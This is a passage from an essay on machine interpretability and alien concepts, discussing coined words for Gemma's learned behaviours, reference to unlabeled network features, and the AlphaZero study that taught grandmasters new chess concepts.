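"Lack" may be less alien than it seems, since an answer that lacks something is likely to be short. For many of the other synonyms, the table suggests that Gemma may partly have been describing what was left of the word the embedding started from. "Solitary", "lone" and "unique" are close in meaning to "single", where one embedding started, and "exact" and "precise" are close to "accurate", where another did. This can't be the whole explanation, because "lengthy" and "unproductive" do fit the trained behaviour.

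A good plug-in score doesn't show that a description is right, because the test measures one effect of a phrase, and phrases with different meanings can have the same effect. For example, the long description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a single random word or a string of characters. It scored 127%, meaning it made Gemma's answers even worse than the training examples did, but wrong answers can also be complete, confident sentences. Hewitt notes that nobody has yet worked out under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

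People could describe all seven behaviours beforehand. Another word, "likely", comes closer to naming a concept that has no description. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on answers to which Gemini gave a higher probability than to a reference answer. When they asked Gemma for a "likely" answer, 67% of its answers met the standard, compared with 28% when they gave it five examples in the prompt. So a word can convey a quality that is hard to convey with a few examples. But Gemma learned this quality without anyone learning what makes an answer likely for Gemini.

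Researchers could apply the same procedure to an unlabeled latent. They would amplify the latent, pair the resulting answers with ordinary ones, and train a new word on the difference. They could then ask the model to explain the word. None of these experiments began with a feature that nobody could label, so it is unknown how good the explanations would be.

### Referring to a content and stating it

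Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about ordinary words. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he meant elms, because some people in his language community can tell the two trees apart.

Nobody can tell what an unlabeled latent responds to, but the network might play the role of Putnam's experts. Suppose dermatologists had never noticed the texture T and defined "blick" as "the property that this feature has the function of detecting". If a theory like Neander's is right, then "blick" refers to T. The definition also allows for error, since lesions under gel bubbles activate the feature without being blick. The dermatologists would need only the concepts of a feature, a property and a function to fix the word's reference.

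Naming a network's feature "blick" doesn't teach people what blick lesions are like. They can't recognise one without running the network, and "this lesion is blick" tells them little more than that the network would detect something in it if it worked properly. The word could become more informative if they found, for example, that blick lesions are more often malignant, are rare in children, and look different under polarised light. With enough such findings, they would understand the word about as well as most people understand "virus". If they never found any such connections, they still wouldn't know what the word names.

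This method can work only if the feature's content is the sort of thing an adjective can express, because the new word in "Give me a ~ answer" takes the place of an adjective. Cappelen and Dever's mysterious factor meets this condition, since we could say that a patient or a flock of birds has it. That is why Eklund does not count it as alien.

A part of a language that is alien in Eklund's sense may have no counterpart in ours. We could still name such a part, for example "state 2250", and truly say that it was active on Tuesday. But our sentence would refer to the state without expressing what the state expresses, just as the title *Mona Lisa* names the painting without showing it. If features are alien in this sense, coining words for them would let us list them but not translate them. Eklund's definition is therefore more useful here, because it separates the cases in which a new predicate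 could express what a feature represents from those in which it couldn't.

The evidence is mixed on whether features combine as words do. Gemma can combine the new words in one prompt. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for answers that were short, numerical and likely at the same time, the new words had a combined success score of 0.48, against 0.39 for examples in the prompt. So the new words behave somewhat like adjectives. But the researchers trained them in an adjective's position, so this result is only weak evidence about the features that networks develop by themselves. Some latents stop activating when an adjective is added to a noun, which suggests that latents don't combine as words do.

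We can lack a word for what one feature represents even when we can say what a group of features represents together. For example, we can say in plain English that a line is 42 characters long, but none of Claude's ten features represents that on its own.

### Teaching people the concept

The alternative to describing an unfamiliar concept is to train people until they have it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play far better than any human by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

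The researchers looked for positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that the search favoured with sequences that it rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which the favoured sequence scored higher at every step. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

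"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for new chess concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations, and kept a candidate only if it was teachable and new. The test for teachability used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. This early version was trained on some of those positions and tested on others. It improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A candidate counted as new if its direction could be reconstructed more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. That removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

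The search concentrated on late layers, where AlphaZero's own games produced slightly more varied activations than human games did. Other research also suggests that unfamiliar concepts are more likely there. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. It identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent something unfamiliar to humans, or the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

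Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles in three phases. First, each tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and a move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

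| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the spread of results implies at least 0.3 when calculated across the 13 concepts. Chance would still not easily produce this gain, though that is less clear with the larger standard error.

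The grandmasters' improvement may not be due to the concepts. As a control, the early AlphaZero also studied random positions, but the grandmasters did not. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's odd solutions, they may simply have started looking for odder moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think it is less likely with such experienced players, who look for surprising ideas all the time.

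One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. Without that advance, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

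Schut and colleagues say that the concept seems to involve using tactical threats for long-term aims, but they warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully and that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also mapped its relation to concepts that chess players already have and found a positive link with White's control of space, which gives it a rough position among familiar concepts.

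If the grandmaster did learn the concept, it was without a word or a satisfactory description for it. That would still count as having the concept on the minimal view, which only requires telling the cases apart. On the richer view, the player would also have to understand why the move is right, and the comments offer some evidence of this. One grandmaster explained that a queen move stopped an enemy knight and prepared a pawn advance, which he or she called "not natural".

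### Unnamed, unlearned and ungraspable features

If a feature has no name but can be described in existing terms, a phrase or a statement of its accuracy conditions is enough, and a new word only saves space. For example, "45 to 65 characters into the line" is a complete description, apart from the range's blurry edges.

Examples may be enough to teach people an unlearned feature they can see, like the texture T, but for an unnamed arrangement of atoms somebody has to find the right conditions. A coined word lets people talk about the property while they look for those conditions. The chess study is the best evidence so far that people can acquire a concept directly from a network. But the researchers selected concepts that another network could learn, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn.

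If humans could not grasp what a feature represents, no amount of teaching would help. We could still calculate the feature's activation on any input, refer to its content as "whatever this feature represents", and perhaps say that one such content lies between two others. But knowing these facts about the content would not let anyone judge whether the feature represented a new case correctly without using the network.

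It would also be hard to know that we had found such a feature. The grandmasters failed to improve on five concepts, and the preprint of the chess study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes one that a grandmaster did not learn. But each grandmaster had only four worked examples per concept, while the early version of AlphaZero went through its training positions up to 50 times. A fairer test would give people as many examples as the network needed and as much time as they wanted. If the network learned and the people did not, the limit would more plausibly lie with the people, because the examples must have contained enough to learn from.
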